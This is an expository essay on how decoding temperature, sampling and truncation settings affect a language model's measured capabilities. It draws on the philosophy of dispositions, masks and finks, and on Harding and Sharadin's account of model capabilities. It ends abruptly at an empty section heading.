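# Decoding temperature and sampling settings as manifestation conditions of model capabilities

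## How a model's probabilities become text, and what a disposition is

Decoding turns a language model's probabilities into text. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, computes a probability for every possible next piece of a text. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to pick one piece and adds it to the text. The longer text then goes back into the model, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Whoever runs the model chooses the decoder's settings. The best known is temperature, a number that controls how often the decoder picks something other than the most probable piece. Changing these settings doesn't change the model, but it can change whether the model's answer to a question is right.

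Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, asked Google's PaLM-2 Large whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. When the decoder took the most probable piece at every step, the model wrongly answered "odd". Wang and Zhou then started the answer with the model's fourth choice for the opening piece and let the decoder continue as before. The model then gave the year, 1964, and correctly called it even. Its weights, the numbers set by training, were the same both times. Wang and Zhou inserted the new opening by hand. A decoder that picks at random would choose it only in some runs, and they found that on questions in this bare format, random picking seldom produces anything other than a direct reply.

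Random picking can also lose an answer that the model would otherwise get. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a word problem about a girl named Yara who buys soccer gear for a total of 115 dollars. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, works through the purchases in turn. Its most probable number for the price of the cleats is 20, which leads to 115. If the decoder draws 30 instead, the model continues from that number and ends at 105. To decide whether PaLM-2 can tell if Cage's birth year is even, or whether Llama can add up Yara's bill, we need an exact account of what the decoder does and some idea of what it means for a thing to be able to do what it is not doing at the moment.

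### From scores to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, from its weights and the text so far. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities. Write z(v) for the logit of token v and T for the temperature, and the probability of v is

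p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a text runs "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", with logits 1.79, 1.10 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles the logits, which squares the exponentials to 36, 9 and 1 and gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, dividing by T halves the logits, which reduces the exponentials to their square roots and gives probabilities of about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The tokens keep the same ranking at every temperature, but the ratios between their probabilities change. "Mat" is 36 times as probable as "roof" at T = 0.5 and about two and a half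 times as probable at T = 2.

At T = 1 the formula returns the model's own probabilities, which training adjusts to fit a body of text. As T falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally probable. T = 0 would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software picks the most likely token. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the default was 0.6 in the configuration file for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 in the inference program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs.

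### From probabilities to a token

Aboulalaâ stresses that the model supplies the full set of probabilities, and that picking a token from it is a separate decision. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random, in proportion to the probabilities. To sample, the decoder lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and draws a random number. With the model's own probabilities, "mat" covers the line from 0 to 0.6, "sofa" from 0.6 to 0.9 and "roof" from 0.9 to 1, so a draw of 0.7 yields "sofa". At T = 0.5, "mat" extends to 0.78, and the same draw yields "mat".

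The random numbers come from an algorithm that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the random seed. Fixing the seed should therefore reproduce a run exactly, but in practice it may not. La Rosa logged a seed for every generation but could not promise identical repeats, because the server handled up to eight requests at once. The seed determines which of the texts allowed by the probabilities is produced, but it has nothing to do with language itself.

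Most deployed decoders also truncate, which means they set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero and scale up the rest so that they add to 1 again. They do this because the vocabulary is so large. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) attributes the incoherence of purely sampled text to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together take up too much probability. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, which is Aboulalaâ's figure, a 500-token answer will almost certainly contain at least one token from it, and the text that follows will build on that token.

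The common truncation rules differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, however the probability is spread among them.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The set is small where the model strongly favours one continuation and large where many are plausible.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a given fraction as probable as the top one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with a fraction of 10%: if the top token has probability 0.8 the floor is 0.08, and if it has only 0.05 the floor drops to 0.005.
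- Top-nσ works on the logits and keeps the tokens within n standard deviations of the highest one.

For the cat sentence the rules come out as follows, with probabilities rounded to two places.

| Setting | mat | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| T = 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| T = 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
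| Nucleus, p = 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| T = 2, then nucleus, p = 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.85, then T = 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 |

The last two rows apply the same settings in a different order. If the decoder applies the temperature first, "mat" and "sofa" together reach only 0.81, short of 0.85, so it keeps "roof" as well. If it truncates first, it removes "roof" before the temperature can raise that token's probability. La Rosa explains that the order matters for nucleus sampling and min-p but not for top-k or top-nσ, which keep the same tokens at every temperature. Aboulalaâ gives temperature first as the convention, but llama.cpp truncates first by default, so a report of "T = 2, top-p 0.85" does not fully specify what the decoder did.

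An answer is usually many tokens long, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The output distribution gives this probability for every possible answer to a prompt. Sampling at T = 1 without truncation draws answers from this distribution, and any other setting draws from an altered one. Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. Suppose "mat" has probability 0.6 and "sofa" has 0.3, but the best continuation after "mat" has probability 0.4 and the best after "sofa" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "mat" and produces an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the best answer with "sofa" has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

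### Counting correct answers

A sampling decoder can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so evaluators ask the same question many times and count the correct answers. Let s be the probability that a single sampled answer to a question is correct. The probability of at least one correct answer in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − s)^k. Pass@1 is the average of s over all the questions in a test, and pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − s)^k. The two can differ widely. For example, a question with s = 0.1 contributes 0.1 to pass@1 and about 0.65 to pass@10.

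Nobody knows s exactly. Evaluators draw N answers to each question, count the c correct ones and estimate. *PythonSaga* (2024) credits the metric to work by Kulal and colleagues in 2019 and the now standard estimator to Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. For a single question the estimator is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of N. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 groups, of which 56 have no correct answer, and the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Any such group is itself a set of k independent draws, so the estimator is unbiased: over many repetitions of the whole exercise it averages out at the true value. The more obvious method, putting c/N in place of s in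 the formula above, gives 0.67 here and for k above 1 errs on the low side on average. For k = 1 the two agree, and the estimate is simply c/N.

Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a question if at least one of its k answers is right, even if no one could tell which. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score a model would get if an oracle that knew the tests in advance picked its best answer. This is close to the real situation of a programmer with a good test suite, but pass@1 is a better measure for a patient with a medical question, who has no such oracle.

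Pass@1 and pass@k also depend on the decoder. Under greedy decoding, repeated answers are in principle identical, so pass@k equals pass@1 for every k. Under sampling, the best temperature can differ between the two measures. Chen and colleagues found that a code model with 679 million parameters had its highest pass@1 at T = 0.2 and its highest pass@100 at T = 0.8.

Counts of rare successes need careful interpretation. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, describe a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, that their model solved in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. The estimator gives a pass@1,024 of 1 at the lower temperature and 0 at the higher. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 samples would still contain no successes about one time in seven.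 Wu and colleagues add that the failed attempts at T = 0.9 never took the line of reasoning the problem needs, but this does not rule out chance.

### Dispositions

When we say that a model can solve a problem it fails on most runs, we are describing what it would or might do under certain conditions. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions, and their stock example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile even if it never breaks. According to Mumford's *Dispositions* (1998), the general mark of a disposition is that the behaviour in question, its manifestation, need not occur. The manifestation conditions are the circumstances in which a thing with the disposition shows it. For fragility, the manifestation is breaking, and the conditions include a knock or a fall.

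Everyday words leave these conditions vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) raises the question of whether twisting and shaking count as conditions for fragility, as striking does, and whether a house of cards breaks when it collapses. It distinguishes conventional dispositions, such as fragility, which have a name but no stated conditions, from canonical ones, which state them, such as the disposition to break in response to a blow. "Can do arithmetic" describes a conventional disposition.

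According to the simplest theory of dispositions, the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed at a given time to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus at that time. On this view, a fragile glass is one that would break if struck. Lewis (1997) states this analysis in *Finkish Dispositions* in order to reject it.

If someone packs the glass in thick foam and strikes the parcel, the glass stays whole. Most people would still say that it was fragile all along, which is why someone packed it. The glass has the disposition even though the "if" sentence is false, so having the disposition cannot be the same thing as the sentence being true. The philosophers Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird raised this objection in the 1990s. Johnston called the packing a mask, meaning something that stops a disposition from showing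 itself without removing it. Bird used the term antidote, after the case of a poison. Kroll (2017) also uses the poison case in *Teleological Dispositions*, where the poison remains disposed to kill even if an antidote would save the person who swallowed it.

A fink, unlike a mask, removes the disposition just as the test arrives. In Lewis's example, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anything hits it. Lewis revised the analysis to handle finks by asking what would happen if the glass kept the inner structure that makes it fragile. This does not help with the foam, because the packed glass keeps that structure and still does not break. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, finds that Lewis's revision solves the problem of finks but not the problem of masks.

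Some philosophers, including Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, defend the simple analysis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their position, the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, but it is disposed to break when struck without packing. The matching "if" sentence, "if the glass were struck without packing, it would break," is true. Both sides agree about what the glass will do in any given situation, but they disagree over whether the foam prevents the glass from showing a disposition it has, or whether the description of its disposition should mention the packing.

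David Manley and Ryan Wasserman instead treat dispositions as a matter of degree. On their account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of striking, and one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of them. Cases where the glass is packed in foam are a minority, so they don't count against its fragility. The proportion is hard to define, however, because there are infinitely many possible cases and no agreed way to weight them. A score such as pass@1 is also a matter of degree, but it avoids this problem only by fixing the decoder, whose probabilities then supply the weights.

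Philosophers also dispute whether a disposition belongs to a thing alone or depends partly on its surroundings. Lewis held that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning that two things that are exactly alike internally and subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. The standard challenge is Sydney Shoemaker's door key, which is disposed to open his front door but loses that disposition when a locksmith changes the lock, although the key itself has not changed. One reply is that the key was only ever disposed to open locks of a certain type, and still is. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and adds other dispositions, such as visibility and vulnerability, that also seem to depend on a thing's surroundings.

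Some dispositions belong to a whole system rather than to any single part. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, describe a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a bulb socket. The circuit is disposed to light any bulb that someone screws in. Each part contributes a disposition of its own, but no single part or pair of parts is disposed to light a bulb.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have developed the view that a machine-learning model's capabilities are dispositions. If a capability is a disposition to give correct answers, something must have that disposition, and a language model offers three candidates: the weights, the output distribution, and the model together with its decoder. The weights stay the same whatever the decoder does. If they have the disposition, greedy decoding might keep PaLM-2 from showing that it knows Cage's birth year, as foam keeps a fragile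 glass from breaking. The output distribution is distinct from the weights because, as Aboulalaâ notes, different weights can define the same distribution. If the distribution has the disposition, what matters is how much probability falls on answers that say "even". If the model and decoder have it together, PaLM-2 under greedy decoding and PaLM-2 under another rule are two systems, which may differ in what they can do.

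## Does a capability belong to the model or to the model with its decoder?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that capabilities belong to the model. They identify a language model with its core function, which takes a list of tokens and returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary. This excludes the temperature, the sampling rule, the random seed and the tokenizer, which splits a user's text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin call all of these background conditions, along with the wording of the prompt. They compare these conditions to the lighting in a room where a man is trying to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in dim light even though he still has the ability to tell them apart.

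Harding and Sharadin draw the line there because evaluators already vary these things while speaking of a single model, and because some evaluations use the probabilities directly without generating text. They admit that the choice is largely a convention. To guide it, they propose the "fixed point perspective", on which a feature of the set-up counts as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. They leave the tokenizer outside the model, even though a model trains with only one, because in an experiment they cite, a different way of splitting up the text raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles.

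### Success when the model "tries"

The simplest account that fits this picture is that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people in machine learning think this way. The account allows for failures under unfavorable conditions, but it also counts accidental successes as capabilities. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will output the right answer without doing any addition.

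Harding and Sharadin therefore add the condition that the model is "trying" to do the task. By this they mean that it is directed at the task, not that it has intentions or a will. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which its outputs reliably succeed across the task's questions when they are best explained by its trying to do the task.

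They also propose a test for whether a model is trying to do the task. Its output should change when the prompt changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Asked "What is 23 + 34?", a model that is trying to add will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that outputs 57 on command fails because its answer stays at 57 when the numbers change. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and counts successes among the rest under several sets of background conditions. The model has the capability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set.

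This test requires a decoder, since the core function returns logits and not "57". Suppose a model gives "57" a probability of 0.8. Under greedy decoding, it answers 57 every time and passes. Under sampling at T = 1, two runs of the same prompt will both give 57 only 64% of the time, so the output often changes even when the prompt doesn't. An evaluator who samples has to check instead whether the probability of "57" holds steady when the prompt is reworded and drops when the numbers change. Harding and Sharadin offer their test as only one way to make the definition concrete, so they could accept this change.

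### Saying what the subject is

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, also treat capabilities as dispositions, but they want to measure them rather than give a yes-or-no answer. They write a disposition as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the context and properties θ of the system. For arithmetic, v is a correct final answer, and π might include the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The evaluator picks these features in advance, then varies them while keeping the system fixed and records how the probability of a correct answer changes. The capability is the resulting curve, or a number read off it, such as the length of the longest calculation the system gets right with high probability.

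The formula has no separate place for the decoder. The decoder's settings could go into θ, as part of the system, or into π, with things like the time allowed for deliberation. The formula has to include them somewhere because changing them moves the curve. Suppose that at each step of a calculation a model gives the right number a probability of 0.9 and one wrong number 0.1, and that any wrong step spoils the answer. At T = 1 the model gets calculations of up to six steps right at least half the time. The limit is two steps at T = 2 and 56 at T = 0.5, and there is no limit under greedy decoding.

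Voudouris and colleagues argue that any measurement should start by specifying the system it describes. "The model" may mean the bare function, the function deployed with its system prompt, sampling strategy and safety filters, or a whole product with search tools attached. They regard these as different systems with different dispositions, and think no single choice is right for every purpose. They say all evaluations should look at the system that users interact with, but safety evaluations may also need to examine the bare model more thoroughly. In their example, someone who tests a fragile glass inside a protective box is measuring the two together, and should not report the result as the fragility of the glass.

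This is compatible with Harding and Sharadin's convention, but it raises some problems for the fixed point rule. Voudouris and colleagues criticise item response theory, a popular statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of systems from the same table of results. They object, among other things, that a system's estimated ability shifts when other systems are added to the table, although the system has not changed. The fixed point rule has a similar weakness. If every company that offered a certain model locked its temperature, as some services do, the rule would count the temperature as part of the model even though the weights had not changed. Harding and Sharadin can reply that they only meant to establish a useful way of speaking. In that case, evaluators can use the rule to decide what to call "the model" but not to decide what has the disposition.

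### When the decoder does the work

If the weights have the disposition, and one set of favourable background conditions is enough to prove it, then whether a model counts as having a capability depends heavily on which decoders are allowed, because some decoders can do the task themselves. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. By luck it could produce any text that a real language model has produced, yet they conclude that very few claims about its abilities are true. UNIFORM is equivalent to a model that gives every token the same logit, so changing the temperature doesn't change its token probabilities.

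Suppose UNIFORM has a decoder that can check sums and draws tokens until one is the right answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and one-token answers, this takes 50,000 draws on average, but the decoder always eventually finds the answer. UNIFORM now reliably adds under some set of background conditions. UNIFORM and the decoder together even pass the test for trying. Changing 23 to 24 in the problem changes the answer to 58, while changing "+" to "plus" leaves the answer the same.

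Philosophers call such cases mimicking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lewis's example of a Hater of Styrofoam, who tears up a styrofoam dish whenever he hears the sound it makes when struck. The dish would break if struck, even though it has no disposition to break. Lewis answered that a breaking counts only if it comes about by a direct and standard process. This would exclude the sum checker if decoding had a standard process, but the software in use has several defaults, and none is obviously the standard one.

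Harding and Sharadin have two replies. The better one comes from the definition of trying, which concerns what the model's own output is directed at. UNIFORM's output is the stream of random tokens before the checker discards any, and that stream is the same for every question. The other reply is that sufficiently complex machinery around a model creates a new model, so UNIFORM with a checker might be a different subject from UNIFORM. This reply is weaker because a sum checker can be a single line of code, and it is objectionable because it contains the answer, however simple the code is.

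One practical check based on this reply is to replace the model with UNIFORM, keep the decoder, and measure the success rate. Success falls to chance with ordinary temperature and truncation settings, but stays at 100% with a checker and unlimited draws. Most real cases lie in between. With a checker and a limit of 100 draws, for example, UNIFORM finds the answer to about one sum in 500, while a model that is right on one draw in ten succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

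We can also measure how much information the model and the checker each contribute. Finding one right token among 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, it supplies 12.3 bits and the checker supplies the other 3.3. If the probability is only 0.001, the model supplies 5.6 bits and the checker supplies 10. Given enough draws, the model and checker will solve the sum in both cases, but in the second it would be misleading to attribute the success to the model.

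A decoder can supply correct answers even without a checker. Harding and Sharadin count the random seed among the background conditions, and a 64-bit seed, a common size, can take about 18 billion billion values. Suppose a model's sampled answers are right one time in ten, and a test has ten questions. Roughly one seed in ten billion will then produce ten correct answers, so nearly two billion seeds will give a perfect score. An evaluator who searched for one of them could report 100%, even though that seed would be no better than any other on an eleventh question.

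Reliability rules this out if it covers new questions as well as old ones. The disposition can therefore still be attributed to the weights if "some decoder" means a rule that uses only the model's probabilities and that the evaluator fixes before seeing the questions. Temperature, top-k, nucleus sampling and min-p can all meet this condition. Wang and Zhou's example of Nicolas Cage's birth year shows how easily an evaluator can break it. "Start with the fourth most probable token" is a permitted rule. But someone who tries one opening after another, and stops at the one that leads to "even" because they know that 1964 is even, is using their own knowledge to check the answers.

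### How much probability is enough

The second candidate is the output distribution, which involves no search over decoders. On this view, an ability is the probability that the model gives to successful answers. Harding and Sharadin come close to this idea when they discuss training on human ratings, which companies use to make models refuse harmful requests. They argue that such training mostly leaves a model able to produce harmful content such as hate speech and only makes it try less often. But if the training worked so well that the model never tried under any prompt, most people would say it had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

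To handle this case, they suggest also requiring the action to be practically available to the model. They measure availability by the total probability of all the texts that would count as performing the action. The total matters because any one long text is improbable. If each token in a 500-token essay has a probability of 0.9, the whole essay has a probability of about 1 in 10²³, even if the model writes a good essay every time.

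Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so without truncation any model, including UNIFORM, has some chance of producing any text. Having an ability must therefore require more than some minimum probability. Manley and Wasserman require breakage in a suitable proportion of cases and let the context determine that proportion. Harding and Sharadin likewise let the threshold depend on what is at stake, and note that for something like hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern. Voudouris and colleagues can avoid a threshold by reporting the whole curve, but anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer, such as a company deciding whether to release a model, will still have to choose one.

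Probability on the right answer can also come from guessing. A model with no information about Cage could put half its probability on "even" when asked whether he was born in an even or an odd year. As with the model that outputs 57 on command, the remedy is to change the question. If the model has the information, the probability of "even" should rise for people born in even years and fall for those born in odd ones.

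The distribution candidate also depends on a temperature. The best argument for treating T = 1 as the model's own setting comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Pretraining compares the model's probabilities at T = 1 with the text, so a probability of 0.6 for "mat" at that setting estimates how often "mat" comes next in text of this kind. At T = 0.5 the probability becomes 0.78, which no longer estimates that frequency.

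Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that pretraining is only one part of training. Developers then train the model on examples of good conversation and on human rankings of its answers, which optimises it for things other than predicting text. After this, the probability the model gives a word no longer estimates how often people write it. Harding and Sharadin point out that the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original distribution, so some of it survives. If the developer samples the model's answers at T = 1 during this later training and rewards the good ones, T = 1 has a new justification, because it is the setting at which the developer was trying to make the answers good. The same justification applies to T = 0.6 if the developer samples at that temperature instead.

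Even for a newly pretrained model, the defence of T = 1 shows only that it is the right setting for measuring how well the model predicts text, and a test of whether the model can add may need a different one. Suppose a model perfectly matched a collection of text in which people get a certain sum wrong one time in ten. At T = 1 it would get the sum wrong equally often, and at a lower temperature it would make fewer errors.

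Simple algebra makes the choice look even more arbitrary. The last step in a standard model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix of weights to produce the logits. If the matrix has no other use in the model, doubling every number in it doubles the logits and changes nothing else. The new weights at T = 1 then give exactly the same probabilities as the old weights at T = 0.5. If a capability belongs to the output distribution at T = 1, the two sets of weights may differ in their capabilities. If weights instead have every capability that appears at some temperature, the two sets have the same capabilities, because the new weights at any temperature give the same probabilities as the old weights at half that temperature.

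### A new subject for every setting

The doubled weights at T = 1 and the original weights at T = 0.5 have the same probability of producing any given text. If capabilities belong to the model and decoder together, these two systems have the same capabilities, and there is no need to decide how much of the temperature is "in" the weights. This view also suits people who use a deployed service, since they never use the weights without a decoder.

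A drawback of attributing capabilities to the model with its decoder is that one set of weights then belongs to infinitely many systems, since temperature can take any positive value. "Llama did better at 0.6 than at 1.0" becomes a comparison between two systems. Harding and Sharadin accept something similar for training, where they count a model before and after fine-tuning as two models. But unlike lowering the temperature, fine-tuning changes what the weights compute. People also say, without naming a temperature, that GPT-4 can pass the bar exam, and they seem to be talking about one thing rather than many systems.

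Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* takes up C. B. Martin's point that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things are each disposed to respond to the other's presence and produce the response jointly. The weights could be disposed to yield correct answers with a suitable decoder, and the decoder could be disposed to yield them with suitable weights. The weights are the more interesting of the two, however. The same sampler works with any model, good or bad, so differences in arithmetic performance between two models with the same sampler come from the weights.

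Once the decoder is named, it makes little difference whether a capability is assigned to the model or to the model with its decoder. "These weights are disposed to answer correctly under greedy decoding" is true in exactly the same cases as "the system made of these weights and a greedy decoder is disposed to answer correctly". Choi and Gundersen similarly include the absence of packing in the glass's disposition. The choice matters when someone claims that a model can do something but names no decoder. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the claim is true if some setting brings out the ability, but a customer may take it to mean that the service will do the task at the setting it uses.

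### Is greedy decoding a mask?

Harding and Sharadin apply the idea of masking to content filters, programs that block harmful text before a user sees it. If a filter worked perfectly, the model and filter together could not produce the harmful text, but the model would keep what Harding and Sharadin call its generic ability. The filter would mask that ability as packing masks fragility, and the model would lack only the ability specific to that deployment. Greedy decoding may seem to mask an ability in the same way in the case of Cage's birth year.

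The comparison fails in one respect. Removing the packing lets the glass break, and switching off the filter lets the harmful text appear, but removing the decoder leaves no text at all. Calling greedy decoding a mask therefore requires treating some other decoder as the unmasked case. But other decoders can also stop correct answers, as a random draw did with Yara's soccer gear, so if greedy decoding is a mask in Cage's case, sampling is a mask in Yara's.

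Philosophers often deal with masks by defining a disposition under standard conditions, so that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck under those conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that such definitions are empty, because "standard" may just mean "such that nothing stops the glass from breaking". The worry is serious for language models, because if the standard decoders for a problem are those that don't prevent the model from solving it, then every model can solve every problem for which some decoder works. A useful standard has to be chosen independently of the result, for instance from the settings in common use.

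Manley and Wasserman's proportions still require a standard, because the proportion of decoder settings under which a model succeeds depends on the scale used to measure them. On this approach, a model would have an ability if it succeeded under a suitable proportion of settings. Suppose an evaluator considers temperatures from 0.1 to 2, and a model solves a problem at every temperature below 0.5 and at none above. Measured by temperature, success covers 21% of the range. But software multiplies the logits by the inverse of the temperature, 1/T, and could just as well use that as the setting. The same range then runs from 0.5 to 10, and success covers 84% of it.

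The mask can also be built into the model's weights. Multiplying the last matrix by 1,000 instead of 2 would make sampling at T = 1 almost indistinguishable from greedy decoding. The weights would then hide, at the normal setting, any ability that greedy decoding had hidden. Choi holds that nothing inside an object can mask one of its dispositions, though several of his critics disagree. On Choi's view, the new weights would lack the ability at T = 1, although setting the temperature to 1,000 would restore the old probabilities exactly.

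### Two copies of the same weights

If masking does not fit, the ability may be extrinsic, meaning that it depends partly on the model's surroundings, as with Shoemaker's door key. Two servers could run identical copies of a model, one with greedy decoding and the other at T = 0.8. If capabilities are intrinsic to the weights, the two copies must have the same capabilities. McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic. If capabilities can be too, one copy may be able to solve a problem that the other can't.

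In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) opposes McKitrick by proposing that an object has a disposition if and only if it would, under a certain condition, interact with another object in a certain way. He argues that this definition is simpler than her account, fits better with the definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" that she and Lewis share, and respects the intuition that an object would keep its dispositions in a world where nothing else existed. By this definition, both copies are disposed to solve the problem when a suitable decoder runs them, and so is a third copy stored on a disk in a drawer.

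Attributing a capability to the model alone works well when a developer wants to know what a model can do before releasing its weights publicly, since the people who download them will choose their own settings. It works less well for properties like vulnerability, which is McKitrick's example. A city stops being vulnerable to attack when its defenders put up a missile shield, though the city itself is unchanged. Someone who asks whether a banking chatbot can leak passwords is asking about vulnerability in this sense, and an answer that applied equally to an undeployed copy of the model would not help the bank. Voudouris and colleagues describe dispositions as intrinsic, so on their view the disposition the bank is asking about would belong to the whole deployed system, including the decoder.

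### Competence and performance

Harding and Sharadin's remark about Kevin and the dim light rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which Chomsky made famous in linguistics. Competence is the underlying capacity, and performance is the behaviour that shows it, well or badly, on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses the distinction to ask when a machine's strange failures reveal a deep difference between its abilities and people's, and when they are only superficial. Millière and Buckner add that performance can mislead in both directions. A model may pass a test because the answers were in its training data, or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

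If a bad temperature is like bad light, a failure at that temperature is little evidence about competence. But we know independently that light affects what Kevin can see and not what he has learned about vases. We are less sure which influences on a language model are unrelated to the ability, so an evaluator could excuse any failure by blaming the settings. Evidence from inside the model would help. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using that information. Such findings concern the weights and do not depend on a sampling rule.

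The comparison with light also suits some tasks better than others. Researchers test grammar by giving a model "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. If "are" has the higher logit, it has the higher probability at every temperature, and researchers can check this without generating any text. So a competence that is visible in a single token can belong to the weights alone.

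Yara's bill is different, because the model works out the rest of the sum from whichever price the decoder drew. A bad draw is more like someone altering Kevin's notes while he is working from them than like dim light. Someone who attributes the capability to the weights can reply that they still have a competence for each step, a tendency to favour the right next number given the text so far. But working out the whole bill in writing also requires a decoder, because without one the model has no earlier steps to continue from.

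## What changing the decoder does to success rates: the mathematics

One unlucky draw spoils Yara's bill, and greedy decoding gets Cage's birth year wrong because it always follows the most probable opening. Both effects follow from the definition of decoding, so we can calculate their size without running a model. The calculations show how much a success rate can change while the weights stay fixed, and they are the same whether a capability belongs to the weights, to the output distribution or to the model with its decoder.

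### Greedy decoding is all or nothing

Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Answers that begin with A are always wrong, and answers that begin with B are right with probability 0.9. Sampling at T = 1 then succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Greedy decoding always picks A, so it never succeeds.

In the opposite case, every answer that begins with A is right and every answer that begins with B is wrong. Greedy decoding now succeeds every time, while sampling succeeds 60% of the time.

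Greedy decoding follows a single path, so its success rate on a question is either 0 or 1. The result depends on which token is most probable at each step, not on the size of the margin. If slight further training lowered A's probability from 0.501 to 0.499 in the first example, success under greedy decoding could jump from 0 to 1, while success under sampling would rise only from 0.449 to 0.451.

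These differences can cancel out in an average. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, greedy decoding scores 50% and sampling scores 48%. The averages alone understate the decoder's effect, which is at least 36 percentage points on every question.

All of this assumes that one token is strictly more probable than all the others. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) states the same condition for the limit as T falls to 0. If two tokens tie for first place, each has half the probability in that limit, and a greedy decoder must break the tie by an arbitrary rule.

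Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, point out that the success rate on a question must be 0 or 1 at temperature 0 and end near 0 at very high temperatures, where the text is close to random. They estimated the curve between these extremes for four open models on programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically with 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all the curves either started at 1 and fell steadily or started at 0, rose to a single peak and fell again. The single peak is an empirical finding, since a curve could have two peaks if one route to the answer worked best at a low temperature and another at a high one.

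### Sharpening tokens is not sharpening answers

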